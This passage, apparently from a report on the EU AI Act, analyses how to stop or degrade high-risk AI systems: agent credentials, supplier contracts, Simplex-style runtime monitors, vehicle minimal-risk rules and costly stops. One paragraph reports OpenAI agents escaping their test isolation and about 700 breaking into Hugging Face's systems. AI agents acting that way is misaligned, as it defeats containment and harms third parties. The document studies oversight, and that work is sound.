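The employer should first stop the recruitment agent from affecting other people by blocking its outgoing email and its access to the job site, then stop the orchestrating program, and then deal with scheduled jobs and any further agents it has started. The company that runs the model may not have to do anything, and switching the model off altogether would also interrupt thousands of customers who have no problem. A component's operator can halt one agent without halting the others only if it can tell them apart. According to Perez, Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 affected all users because the company could not sort them by nationality.

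The agent therefore needs its own account. If it uses the recruiter's email account, revoking the credentials also locks her out when she needs to write to candidates, much as the cutout switches on flight 302 disabled the pilots' own electric trim. A separate account also makes it easier to find everything the agent sent.

Short-lived credentials end an agent's access when they expire, even if a stop command never arrives. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. Providers can apply the same idea to ordinary accounts. If the agent's access expires every ten minutes unless a separate service renews it, the employer can stop the agent by ending the renewals. An agent that sends five messages a minute could still send up to 50 before its access expires, so the provider should use expiry as a back-up to immediate revocation.

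Providers can also reduce the cleanup needed after a halt. Perez cites advice from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, to give an agent only the permissions its task requires and to have a person approve consequential actions. These measures do not stop a running agent, as Perez points out, but an agent that can only draft interview invitations leaves unsent drafts when it stops.

#### Several companies, one stop

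Perez finds that no law in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployed agent runs on, and proposes requiring whoever controls each of them to maintain the ability to stop the agent there. The proposal makes most sense for an agent whose operator refuses to stop it or has lost control of it. An employer that wants to stop its own recruitment agent needs working controls over the orchestrating program, the credentials and the tools, rather than a switch in the processors.

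The parts of a system may belong to different companies. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. Perez notes that the article does not address what they owe each other when somebody has to stop the system. The provider can add those terms to the same agreement, including whom to call at night, how quickly the supplier must cut off a single customer's agent, and how long the supplier keeps the logs. Buyers should ask to see these terms, because most developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features, according to a review of thirty deployed agents cited by Perez.

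Contracts do not help with connections that nobody knew about. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a security test, communicated through a shared store of software components, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion at its own end without knowing where it came from, which protected the company but did not halt the agents. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Perez counts the agents' communication channel as another place where a halt could apply.

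Halting the agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already done elsewhere. If the recruitment agent offered interview times to twelve candidates before the employer stopped it, their replies will keep arriving in a mailbox that only the agent read. Unless the halting procedure gives the recruiter that mailbox and the list of offers, the candidates may turn up for interviews that nobody at the employer knows about.

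## When should a system keep running in a reduced mode?

If halting a recruitment agent causes a missed interview, the harm is small. Some other high-risk systems do work that people may need at any minute, such as AI that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which Annex III also lists. If a dispatcher notices on a Saturday night that the system ranks callers with chest pain too low, she may prefer to keep it running in a reduced mode, with fewer functions, a lower speed or a simpler controller.

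### Fail-safe, fail-soft and fail-operational

Engineers classify designs by what happens after something breaks. Usage varies, but the terms most often mean the following.

- A fail-safe system stops its function and enters a safe state. A railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks is fail-safe.
- A fail-soft system carries on with less. After a sensor fault, many car engines limit their own power so that the driver can still reach a garage.
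- A fail-operational system carries on with its full function, at least for a while. On an airliner, the remaining flight computers take over when one fails.

The right design depends on whether the system can reach a safe state when it fails, and on what people lose if the task stops. A factory press can be fail-safe because a motionless press is safe and the only loss is production. An airliner over the ocean may be hours from a runway, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, although its entertainment screens can shut off. A benefits office can stop deciding applications for a day but not for a month, so a fail-soft design suits it.

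Emergency calls must always be answered and ranked, so that task has to be fail-operational. The AI can stop if the dispatchers can rank the calls themselves.

All three terms describe responses to a failure, but a provider that has built a reduced mode can also let a person trigger it.

### The Simplex architecture

Some AI controllers are too complex for engineers to prove safe. The Simplex architecture, a design from control engineering, lets them use such a controller anyway, with a simpler one ready to take over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

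- A complex controller does the work. It may be adaptive and needs no safety guarantee.
- A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A decision module, or monitor, checks the machine's condition and the complex controller's proposed actions, and switches to the safety controller if those actions could be dangerous.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

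A safety controller has to take over before the machine breaks a safety limit, while it can still prevent that. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states. A state is admissible if it meets all the safety constraints and operating limits. It is recoverable if the safety controller, starting from there, can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. Every recoverable state is admissible, but not every admissible state is recoverable. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) ten metres from a wall has not hit anything, so its state may be admissible, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the safety controller before the car leaves the recoverable set.

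### How late can the switch come?

Suppose an AI drives a car at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The safety controller brakes in a straight line at 4 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. At speed *v*, with delay *t* and braking *a*, the car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. It travels 7.5 metres during the delay and 28.1 metres while braking, so the safety controller must take over at least about 35.6 metres from the obstacle.

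| Speed | Braking | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Latest switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 4 m/s² | 7.5 m | 28.1 m | 35.6 m |
| 15 m/s | 2 m/s², on a slippery road | 7.5 m | 56.3 m | 63.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 8 m/s², an emergency stop | 7.5 m | 14.1 m | 21.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 4 m/s² | 15 m | 112.5 m | 127.5 m |

A real monitor also needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks. A monitor set to exactly 35.6 metres would leave the AI in control at 36 metres and switch at 34.5, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The monitor should switch at the first check where the car is within 37.1 metres. If the AI could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the threshold rises to about 38 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general form of this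 common technique, in which the designer shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of each time step.

A large safety margin can make a system intervene when it doesn't need to. If the designer assumes a slippery road in all weathers, the car will brake 64 metres from a parked van that the AI could easily have steered around. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews several ways of calculating when to switch from the AI to the safety controller. One is to derive a formula in advance that covers only the next control period, which keeps the computation small. Another is to calculate, while the machine is running, which states it could reach. Some designs also replace the single safety controller with several layers of fallback, which makes them less cautious.

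### What Simplex adds to a stop button

A stop button can trigger the same switch to the safety controller that the monitor does. Because the monitor keeps the car in a recoverable state, the safety controller can bring it to rest whenever a person presses the button, so she does not have to weigh the consequences first.

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), its safety guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module. Running them on separate hardware can reduce this risk. The monitor also needs its own way of detecting obstacles. If it relies on the AI's camera software and that software doesn't recognise a pedestrian, neither controller will brake.

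The third condition is that a person's stop command must latch, as it does on a lathe. The monitor also returns control to the complex controller once the machine is safe and stable. That is reasonable when the monitor made the switch itself, but after a person has pressed stop, it would cancel that person's decision.

Simplex also changes what engineers need to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought in which engineers concentrate their verification on the safety controller, the monitor and the switching logic so that they can certify a machine whose main controller they cannot verify. For the provider of an AI system, that is a much smaller task than verifying a neural network.

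The idea of a recoverable state can also help with administrative decisions. In the housing benefit example, the city's six officials could check about 100 past decisions a day on top of their new applications. If the city wants to correct any wrong decision within five working days, it can have at most 500 unchecked decisions at a time. An ordinary program could count them and hold back further letters at 500. This limit depends on how accurately the city estimates its staff's speed, and a refusal can still do harm within five days.

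### How a driverless car stops

Road vehicles have the most developed rules on reduced operation, although Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

The central term, "minimal risk condition", comes from SAE J3016, an engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. In January 2020 the British standards body BSI defined it as a state that makes a collision as unlikely as possible when a trip cannot be completed. By June, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) required a "stable, stopped condition". A car driving along the hard shoulder at walking pace does not meet this later definition.

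The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and the minimal risk manoeuvre as the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to that state. If a fault does not significantly affect the driving system, the vehicle may respond safely and keep driving, for instance with a lower maximum speed. If a failure prevents the system from driving, or the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except after a severe failure.

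How the car gets there depends on what still works. On a motorway, the options form a ladder:

| Step | What must still work | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the driver to take over | The whole driving system, for several seconds | The driver is asleep or slow to respond |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | A vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Stop on the hard shoulder | Sensors and steering good enough to change lanes | Traffic passes close to people getting out |
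| Leave the motorway and park | Nearly everything, perhaps for minutes | Another part fails on the way |

The first step, asking a driver to take over, is possible only where someone is ready to drive. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping, requires such a driver. The car normally has to give the driver at least ten seconds before it starts the manoeuvre that brings it to a stop, though it can start at once after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres braking at 4 m/s². Because it must be able to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after the request, its steering and brakes have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault.

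The 2022 regulation also gives passengers a stop function by requiring that they be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. An operator on board or at a remote site may also request the manoeuvre if the manufacturer's safety concept includes such an operator. Neither kind of operator may drive the car, and the automated driving system carries out the manoeuvre. This is adequate for a passenger who feels ill, but much less useful to one who can see that the system has missed a lorry ahead, because the same system would choose where and how to stop.

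The car may leave the minimal risk condition only once its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. This rule is weaker than the one for a lathe, where a person must always reset the stop button. An operator can also ask the stopped car to move at up to 6 km/h to a better place nearby, using the systems that still work.

### Vehicle rules from 2026

In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself with nobody driving. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must go straight to the minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage to itself. The approval tests must show that somebody outside the car can override or deactivate the system. The rules also limit needless halts, since a brief positioning error that makes the car appear to have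 left its permitted area is not a reason to stop. Stopping is comparatively easy at 30 km/h, because the car needs only about 13 metres with the same delay and braking as before.

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report. They are not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified its member countries that Regulation 185, the version for countries that recognise each other's approvals, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

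The new rules refer to a "mitigated" risk condition, a more modest term than "minimal". *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, explains that the rules specify when a car must reach this condition but not how or where. The car should come to a full stop with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or at the nearest parking spot.

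Because of this flexibility, a car that stops just beyond a blind bend could count as a success. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that manufacturers would have to report a car that fails to reach the condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain circulated a list of open questions in September 2026 about how to define the condition, how to assess its risks and what must happen afterwards.

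Two proposals deal with giving control back to a person. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* page lists a German and British proposal of December 2025 to let automated driving fall back to assisted driving, in which a person drives with the car's help. This reduced mode depends entirely on the person being alert. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council proposed that the system should have to respond when a user asks to switch it off. It would give up control gradually, and could take it back if nobody was driving the car safely.

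### Reduced modes for decisions

A provider can limit what decision-making software does, even though the software has no equivalent of a car pulling over to the hard shoulder. The city's housing benefit system, which counted tax refunds as monthly income, could keep running in at least three reduced modes.

In advice-only mode, the system proposes and an official decides. The fault still affects the proposals, so this helps only if officials really check them. The six officials can check about 180 a day. If they receive 400, they will probably approve them unread, and the system will in effect be deciding again. An official who reaches her own view before seeing the proposal is harder to mislead, but the system saves her little time.

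The city could also limit the system to low-risk cases, for example by letting awards go out and holding every refusal for an official. On the day of the halt, 30% of the letters were refusals, so officials would handle about 12 of the 40 new applications a day. This works because the known fault never made an award too large. If nobody knows what the fault is, the choice of low-risk cases is a guess. An ordinary program should do the sorting, because a faulty model's estimate of its own confidence may also be wrong.

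With fixed rules, the AI stops altogether and a conventional program grants benefit to anyone who passes a few tests that officials wrote, such as having a single salary and a rent below the local limit. The program sends everyone else to the staff. It decides fewer cases, but anyone can read its rules.

Providers of general-purpose AI already use something similar. Perez describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This resembles a Simplex switch, but the weaker model is safer because it can do less. Nobody has verified it the way engineers verify a safety controller.

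### Does a reduced mode satisfy the Act?

If the dispatcher's control only reduces what the AI does with emergency calls, whether the provider has complied with Article 14(4)(e) depends on which of two ways the text is read.

The Act can be read to allow a reduced mode, since switching a system to one is clearly a way to "intervene" in its operation. Oversight measures must also suit the risks and the context of use, and people might die if a system that handles emergency calls halted suddenly. A provider could add that safety engineers have long accepted safe states in which equipment keeps running under control.

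On the strict reading, the system must be able to "come to a halt", and a system that still ranks half the calls has not halted. AESIA's demand for "immediate deactivation" supports this reading. A provider that offers only a reduced mode has also decided in advance which part of the system will remain trustworthy. If the fault is in that part, the dispatcher can do nothing about it.

The strict reading better describes what the provider must offer, because the overseer chooses whether to intervene or interrupt. It is less demanding than it looks, since the text requires only the AI system to halt and the task need not stop. A reduced mode can count as a halt if the AI no longer performs the function that made it high-risk.

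| Reduced mode | What the AI still does | Does it count as a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump on its preset rate | Nothing | Yes |
| Housing benefit by fixed rules | Nothing | Probably |
| Housing benefit, awards only | Decides some applications | No |
| CV sorter, advice only | Ranks every applicant | No |
| Emergency calls ranked by a simpler AI model | Ranks every call | No, unless the simpler model is a separate fallback |

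Fixed rules do well on this test partly because of the Act's definition of AI. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the city would be replacing its AI system with ordinary software. The last row is the hardest to judge because a provider could call almost any backup model a separate fallback. The decision should depend on whether the backup can share the fault, for instance because the provider trained both models on the same data.

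A provider may still argue that no safe halt exists because nothing else can do the job. Software that balances an electricity grid within milliseconds might be an example. In that case a reduced mode may be the most that is "appropriate and proportionate". But the provider should have to show that it looked for a fallback. The fallback need not match the AI's performance, since the safety controller in Simplex only has to keep the equipment safe.

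Most providers can avoid the dispute by offering both a "reduce" and a "stop" control. On a slow system such as the benefits software, the two can appear side by side on the screen. Where the overseer has only seconds to act, one press should put the system in whichever state is safest, and a second step should complete the halt.

### When a temporary mode becomes permanent

A reduced mode removes much of the pressure to repair the system. After a full halt, people complain within days, but if the software still handles most cases, the repair competes with other work, and a reduced mode that a manager approved for a week may still be in use a year later.

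Meanwhile the city may lose its ability to halt the system. Suppose fixed rules decide 25 of the 40 applications that arrive each day, leaving 15 for the officials, enough work for one person. The city moves four of its six officials to other departments. The remaining two can decide 30 applications a day. If someone then finds an error in the rules and switches them off, all 40 applications go to the two officials, and the backlog grows by ten a day.

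Like emergency operation in cars, a reduced mode for software needs a time limit. A deployer could have it end in a full halt after ten working days, for example, unless a named manager renews it and records why. An automatic halt would be dangerous for a system used for emergency calls, so reaching the deadline should trigger an alert to senior management instead. In both cases, the deployer should keep enough trained staff to cope with a full halt throughout the reduced mode. The deployer's duty to suspend a risky system also applies in reduced mode.

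## What if stopping the system causes harm?

A dispatcher who halts an emergency-call system outright may lengthen the wait for the next caller with chest pain. Trained reserve staff can make up for much of that delay, but they cannot help when the harm comes from how suddenly a system stops or where it stops.

### When the stop releases energy

A refinery or chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power without regard to the material's state can cause the explosion or gas release the shutdown was meant to prevent. Under American workplace law, a court that orders dangerous work to end must let the operator end it "in a safe and orderly manner".

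On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant pressed the emergency shutdown button. It drove control rods into the reactor to slow the reaction, but the rods' graphite sections briefly sped it up in the lower part of the core. Explosions destroyed the reactor within seconds. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers judged that the shutdown may well have been the decisive contributory factor. The operators had already made the reactor very unstable, with far too few rods inserted, and the button would have worked under normal conditions. Engineers therefore need to test a stop in the abnormal conditions in which people are likely to use it.

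A train parked on a slope also stores energy. In July 2013 an engineer left a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes fed by the lead locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. This was sensible in itself, but it cut off the air supply to the brakes. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died in the fire and explosions.

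### When the stop takes away balance

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power can make it fall on someone nearby. Boston Dynamics' programming documentation for Spot, its four-legged robot, describes two levels of stop. One cuts power to the motors immediately, like a category 0 stop. The other lets the robot settle first, which is gentler but, like a category 1 stop, relies on controls that may have failed.

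Stopping an escalator can also make riders lose their balance. Perez reports that ordinary halts on Washington's metro used a "glide stop", which slowed the steps over up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). From a speed of half a metre per second, stopping over that distance takes about six seconds. An emergency stop acts at once and can throw people down the steps. But if a rider's scarf is caught in the machinery, another 1.5 metres of travel could be fatal, so no single way of stopping suits every rider.

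### When the system stops in the wrong place

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. That was the safest state available, but the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect where she was. The taxi therefore began to pull over, which is a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour, according to California's motor vehicle department. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay put after such a crash.

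On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, waited in the road. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some robotaxis blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, so retrieval crews may have had to free them in a particular order.

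The fullest figures come from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to the state regulator:

| Measure, 20 December 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the outage area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Stoppages of more than two minutes | 1,593 |
| Share that ended with the car driving on without manual retrieval | 96% |
| Delay to an ambulance behind a stalled car | 40 minutes |
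| Emergency dispatchers' calls to Waymo's hotline, about 3 to 8 p.m. | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in total |

SFCTA, the county transport authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stoppages for the number of cars. It counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with the remaining 4%. The city warns that its records are incomplete and that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

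Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., then told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending the service prevented new trips but did not clear the cars already stuck in the road.

### When people lose a service

On 14 August 2003, an automatic device in Ohio disconnected a major power line that had no short circuit. Other lines had already failed, and heavy current and low voltage on this one produced the same readings as a short circuit. The disconnection protected the line, but its load moved to other lines, which disconnected in turn. Within minutes, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. The joint American and Canadian inquiry identified the loss of that line as the start of the uncontrolled cascade.

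Each disconnection was safe for the equipment it protected, but not for the people who relied on the network.

### Emergency calls, triage and utilities

Besides the ranking of emergency calls, Annex III covers AI systems used in other services that people cannot do without for long. It lists systems that set priorities for sending ambulances or rank emergency patients, and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

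Stopping an AI that ranks emergency calls may be safe on an ordinary evening but dangerous in a disaster, when the control room is busier. Suppose six dispatchers handle 50 calls an hour, and each call takes four minutes with the AI and five and a half without it. If the AI stops, the work rises from 200 to 275 minutes an hour, which is within the 360 minutes the dispatchers have between them. But during San Francisco's power cut, emergency calls were about 40% above the daily average. The same increase here would mean 70 calls an hour, or 385 minutes of work without the AI, and the queue would grow by four or five callers every hour until calls fell or more dispatchers arrived.

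The London Ambulance Service's new dispatch computer locked up shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November 1992, and the back-up did not take over. Staff recovered details of calls from voice recordings and went back to paper. The official inquiry found that the failure had little effect on operations, largely because few people were calling at that hour. The software wasn't AI and nobody had chosen to stop it, but staff had to keep working without it, as dispatchers would after pressing a stop button.

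Hospital triage is easier to hand back to people, because nurses can rank patients using a printed scale. The patients most at risk from a stop are those the software has already ranked, because if the screen goes blank, staff may not know who arrived first or who reported chest pain. A safer halt leaves the last list visible, marks it as unreliable, and shows arrival times and symptoms so that nurses can reassess patients the software may have ranked too low.

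In water and electricity supply, a safety component protects the network but is not needed to run it. Recital 55 of the Act gives water pressure monitors as an example. Halting such a monitor leaves the pumps running without protection, and halting the pumps as well would cut off water to homes and fire hydrants. The better safe state is probably a fixed, lower pressure with mechanical relief valves and an engineer watching the gauges. This state is safe only while an engineer is there, so the utility needs staff who can take over from her.

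### How sure must the overseer be?

The overseer rarely knows whether a fault is real, but she can compare the expected harm from continuing with the expected harm from stopping. Suppose a real fault would do 100 units of harm if the system continued, and stopping does 20 units of harm whether or not there is a fault. If the probability of a fault is *p*, the expected harm from continuing is 100*p*, so she should stop when *p* exceeds 20%.

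The threshold is the cost of stopping divided by the harm that stopping would still prevent.

| Situation | Harm still preventable | Cost of stopping | Stop if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Good fallback | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Half the harm already done | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Control room overloaded | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Stopping is worse than the fault | 100 | 120 | Never |

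A good fallback lets the overseer stop the system on much weaker evidence. Suppose the emergency-call system develops a serious fault in one shift out of 200. A monitor detects 90% of these faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of normal shifts. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real fault is only about 18%, because faults are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones. At that probability, the dispatcher should stop the system if there is a good fallback, and otherwise keep it running for the moment.

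She can also check before deciding whether to stop. Suppose comparing twenty recent rankings with the callers' symptoms would show whether the fault is real, and a real fault would do 10 units of harm during the check. If the fault is real, the total harm is those 10 units plus the 20 from stopping. If it isn't, checking does almost no harm. With an 18% chance of a fault, the expected harm is about 5.5 units for checking first, 18 for continuing and 20 for stopping at once. But if a real fault would do 60 units of harm during the check, the expected harm of checking first rises to about 15. With the good fallback, stopping immediately is then clearly better, because it does only 5 units of harm.

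These figures are hard to obtain in practice, and adding them together hides who is harmed. The caller ranked too low because of the fault and the caller who waits longer because of the halt are different people. Harm to rights is even harder to quantify. Teichmann (2026) points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or intrusion on privacy, and leaves many such choices to developers, standards bodies and regulators.

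Dispatchers should not have to do this calculation during a shift. The provider knows most about what a fault would do, and the deployer knows how many people it has on duty. Together they can turn the calculation into simple instructions. For example, dispatchers could be told to stop the system if, within an hour, it ranks two callers with chest pain below one with a sprained ankle, and to call in extra staff before stopping it if the room is already full.

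### Making the stop less harmful

An **ordered shutdown** halts the parts in a set sequence, as in a refinery or the CV sorter's halting procedure. It takes time, and every added step can fail. Attackers can also target the software that runs the sequence. In 2017, according to Perez, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the safety controllers meant to shut the plant down. They discovered it only because it had accidentally caused a shutdown.

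A **delayed stop** lets the system reach a safer place before it halts. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations the driver decides whether to carry on to the next one. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke from a motor filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The doors stayed shut and nobody told them that the alarm had worked, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 passengers left by themselves from a train that was only partly in the platform. If an AI system delays a stop, it should immediately show that it has received the command and how long the halt will take.

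A **zoned stop** halts only one part of the system. The dispatcher might switch off the AI for calls about chest pain and keep it on for all other calls. This disrupts less than a full halt but, like a reduced mode, does not replace one.

A **confirmation step** prevents needless stops or restarts. Waymo's outage shows that remote staff can become a bottleneck when many systems ask for confirmation at once. Each request may have been reasonable, but a single event caused most of them. The company declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car. It has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This shortens the queue, but it also means that people check fewer decisions. A confirmation step also needs a default for when nobody answers, and waiting in a traffic lane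 is a poor default.

A **staffed fallback** lowers the threshold most, but is usually the most expensive option. Staffing one extra control-room desk day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays and sickness. Two desks would take ten employees, costing €500,000 a year at €50,000 each. A deployer can reduce this cost by giving the staff other work until they are needed, or by agreeing with a neighbouring control room to take its overflow. The second arrangement fails if a disaster hits both control rooms. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the same worry about robotaxis in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), where he called on regulators to require proof that the companies could handle an earthquake.

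Finally, the deployer can **limit who may stop what**. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. This keeps an untrained person from halting a plant abruptly, but other workers who see a danger have to persuade someone else to act. Letting anyone stop the system invites misuse. The train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Making the control hard to find is worse. Washington's transit authority didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

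### Can a provider limit the stop under Article 14?

The "safe state" requirement already covers most cases where stopping could cause physical harm, such as a robot that would fall on someone or a machine that would block an ambulance. Article 14(4)(e) sets no time limit, so a provider can also build in a short delay or a shutdown sequence without an exemption.

The term "safe state" is harder to apply when stopping the system causes harm by cutting off a service. On the sounder reading, the provider of an emergency-call system has to ensure that it leaves usable information behind when it halts, and explain in the instructions how many staff the fallback needs, while the deployer has to find those staff. A provider could argue instead that the system is safe when it is off and that staffing the control room is solely the deployer's responsibility. The Act partly supports that argument,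 because it regulates the AI system and does not require the deployer to keep ambulances running. But human oversight is meant to reduce risks to health and safety, and a halt that leaves callers unanswered increases them.

The Act does not clearly require organisations to be able to keep working when an AI system is stopped. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to keep up a minimum level of essential services during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients or maintain water supplies, with the level set for each sector. He finds no such duty in existing continuity law, but the rules he cites are American. The EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, NIS 2, requires business continuity measures but does not specifically require an organisation to be able to work without AI.

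Proportionality allows a provider to limit a stop, for instance by delaying it or dividing it into zones, if doing so reduces the total harm. It is a weaker reason for leaving the stop out. Parliament's exception for interference that increases risk was left out of the final text, and even machinery law waives the emergency stop device only where it would not lessen the risk. The harm from stopping also depends on what the provider and deployer have prepared. If a halt is dangerous only because nobody paid for a fallback, the provider could have helped to remove the danger it is relying on.

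How much the parties must spend on removing the risk of harm from stopping is debatable. Teichmann reads the Act as requiring providers to reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, a test from industrial safety law. Article 9 refers to reducing risks through design as far as "technically feasible", which sounds stricter. Under either test, a provider would struggle to justify not leaving the last triage list on the screen when the system stops, because doing so costs so little.

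California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Act has no such rule for overseers.

### Who pays for a wrongful stop?

Suppose the dispatcher halts a system that was working, and a caller dies while waiting. Article 14 does not settle who is liable, so that depends mostly on national law and contracts.

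The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a design defect made the halt dangerous, the caller's family could claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. If the stop worked properly but the control room had too few staff, they would have to claim against the ambulance service instead. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so an employer that halts its CV sorter for a day and misses a good candidate would have no claim.

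It may also be impossible to establish who stopped the system. Perez cites a 1997 Maryland case in which a customer was hurt when a department store escalator stopped suddenly. The court refused to infer that the store was at fault, because anybody could have pressed the button. A log showing which overseer stopped an AI system, when, and the reason they gave would avoid that uncertainty.

Firms can also lose money when a public authority orders a stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the American government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the moratorium was probably not the only cause.

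London's transport byelaws offer a model for protecting the individual overseer. They make it an offence to use an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so a passenger who honestly and reasonably mistakes steam for smoke and pulls the alarm commits no offence. An employer could put the same rule in its staff policy, and agree with the provider that a reasonable stop carries no penalty under their contract.

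## Do people stop systems in time?

Protecting overseers who stop a system by mistake helps only if overseers stop systems in time. Pilots, metro riders and companies that run AI systems have often not used a stop that was available.

### Four stages of a human stop

A person who stops a system has to notice the problem, decide to stop, reach the control and wait for the system to halt. If noticing takes 20 seconds, deciding 10, reaching the control 5 and halting 2, the total is 37 seconds. In that time, a system that makes 120 decisions a minute makes 74 more. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers about 514 metres, or about 500 if it slows evenly over the last two seconds.

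The table shows what different improvements would save. The distances assume full speed throughout.

| Design | Notice | Decide | Reach | Halt | Total | Further decisions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 s | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s | 37 s | 74 | 514 m |
| System halts twice as fast | 20 s | 10 s | 5 s | 1 s | 36 s | 72 | 500 m |
| Control within reach | 20 s | 10 s | 1 s | 2 s | 33 s | 66 | 459 m |
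| Written rule on when to stop | 20 s | 3 s | 5 s | 2 s | 30 s | 60 | 417 m |
| Alert when something goes wrong | 2 s | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s | 19 s | 38 | 264 m |
| Alert, rule and control within reach | 2 s | 3 s | 1 s | 2 s | 8 s | 16 | 111 m |
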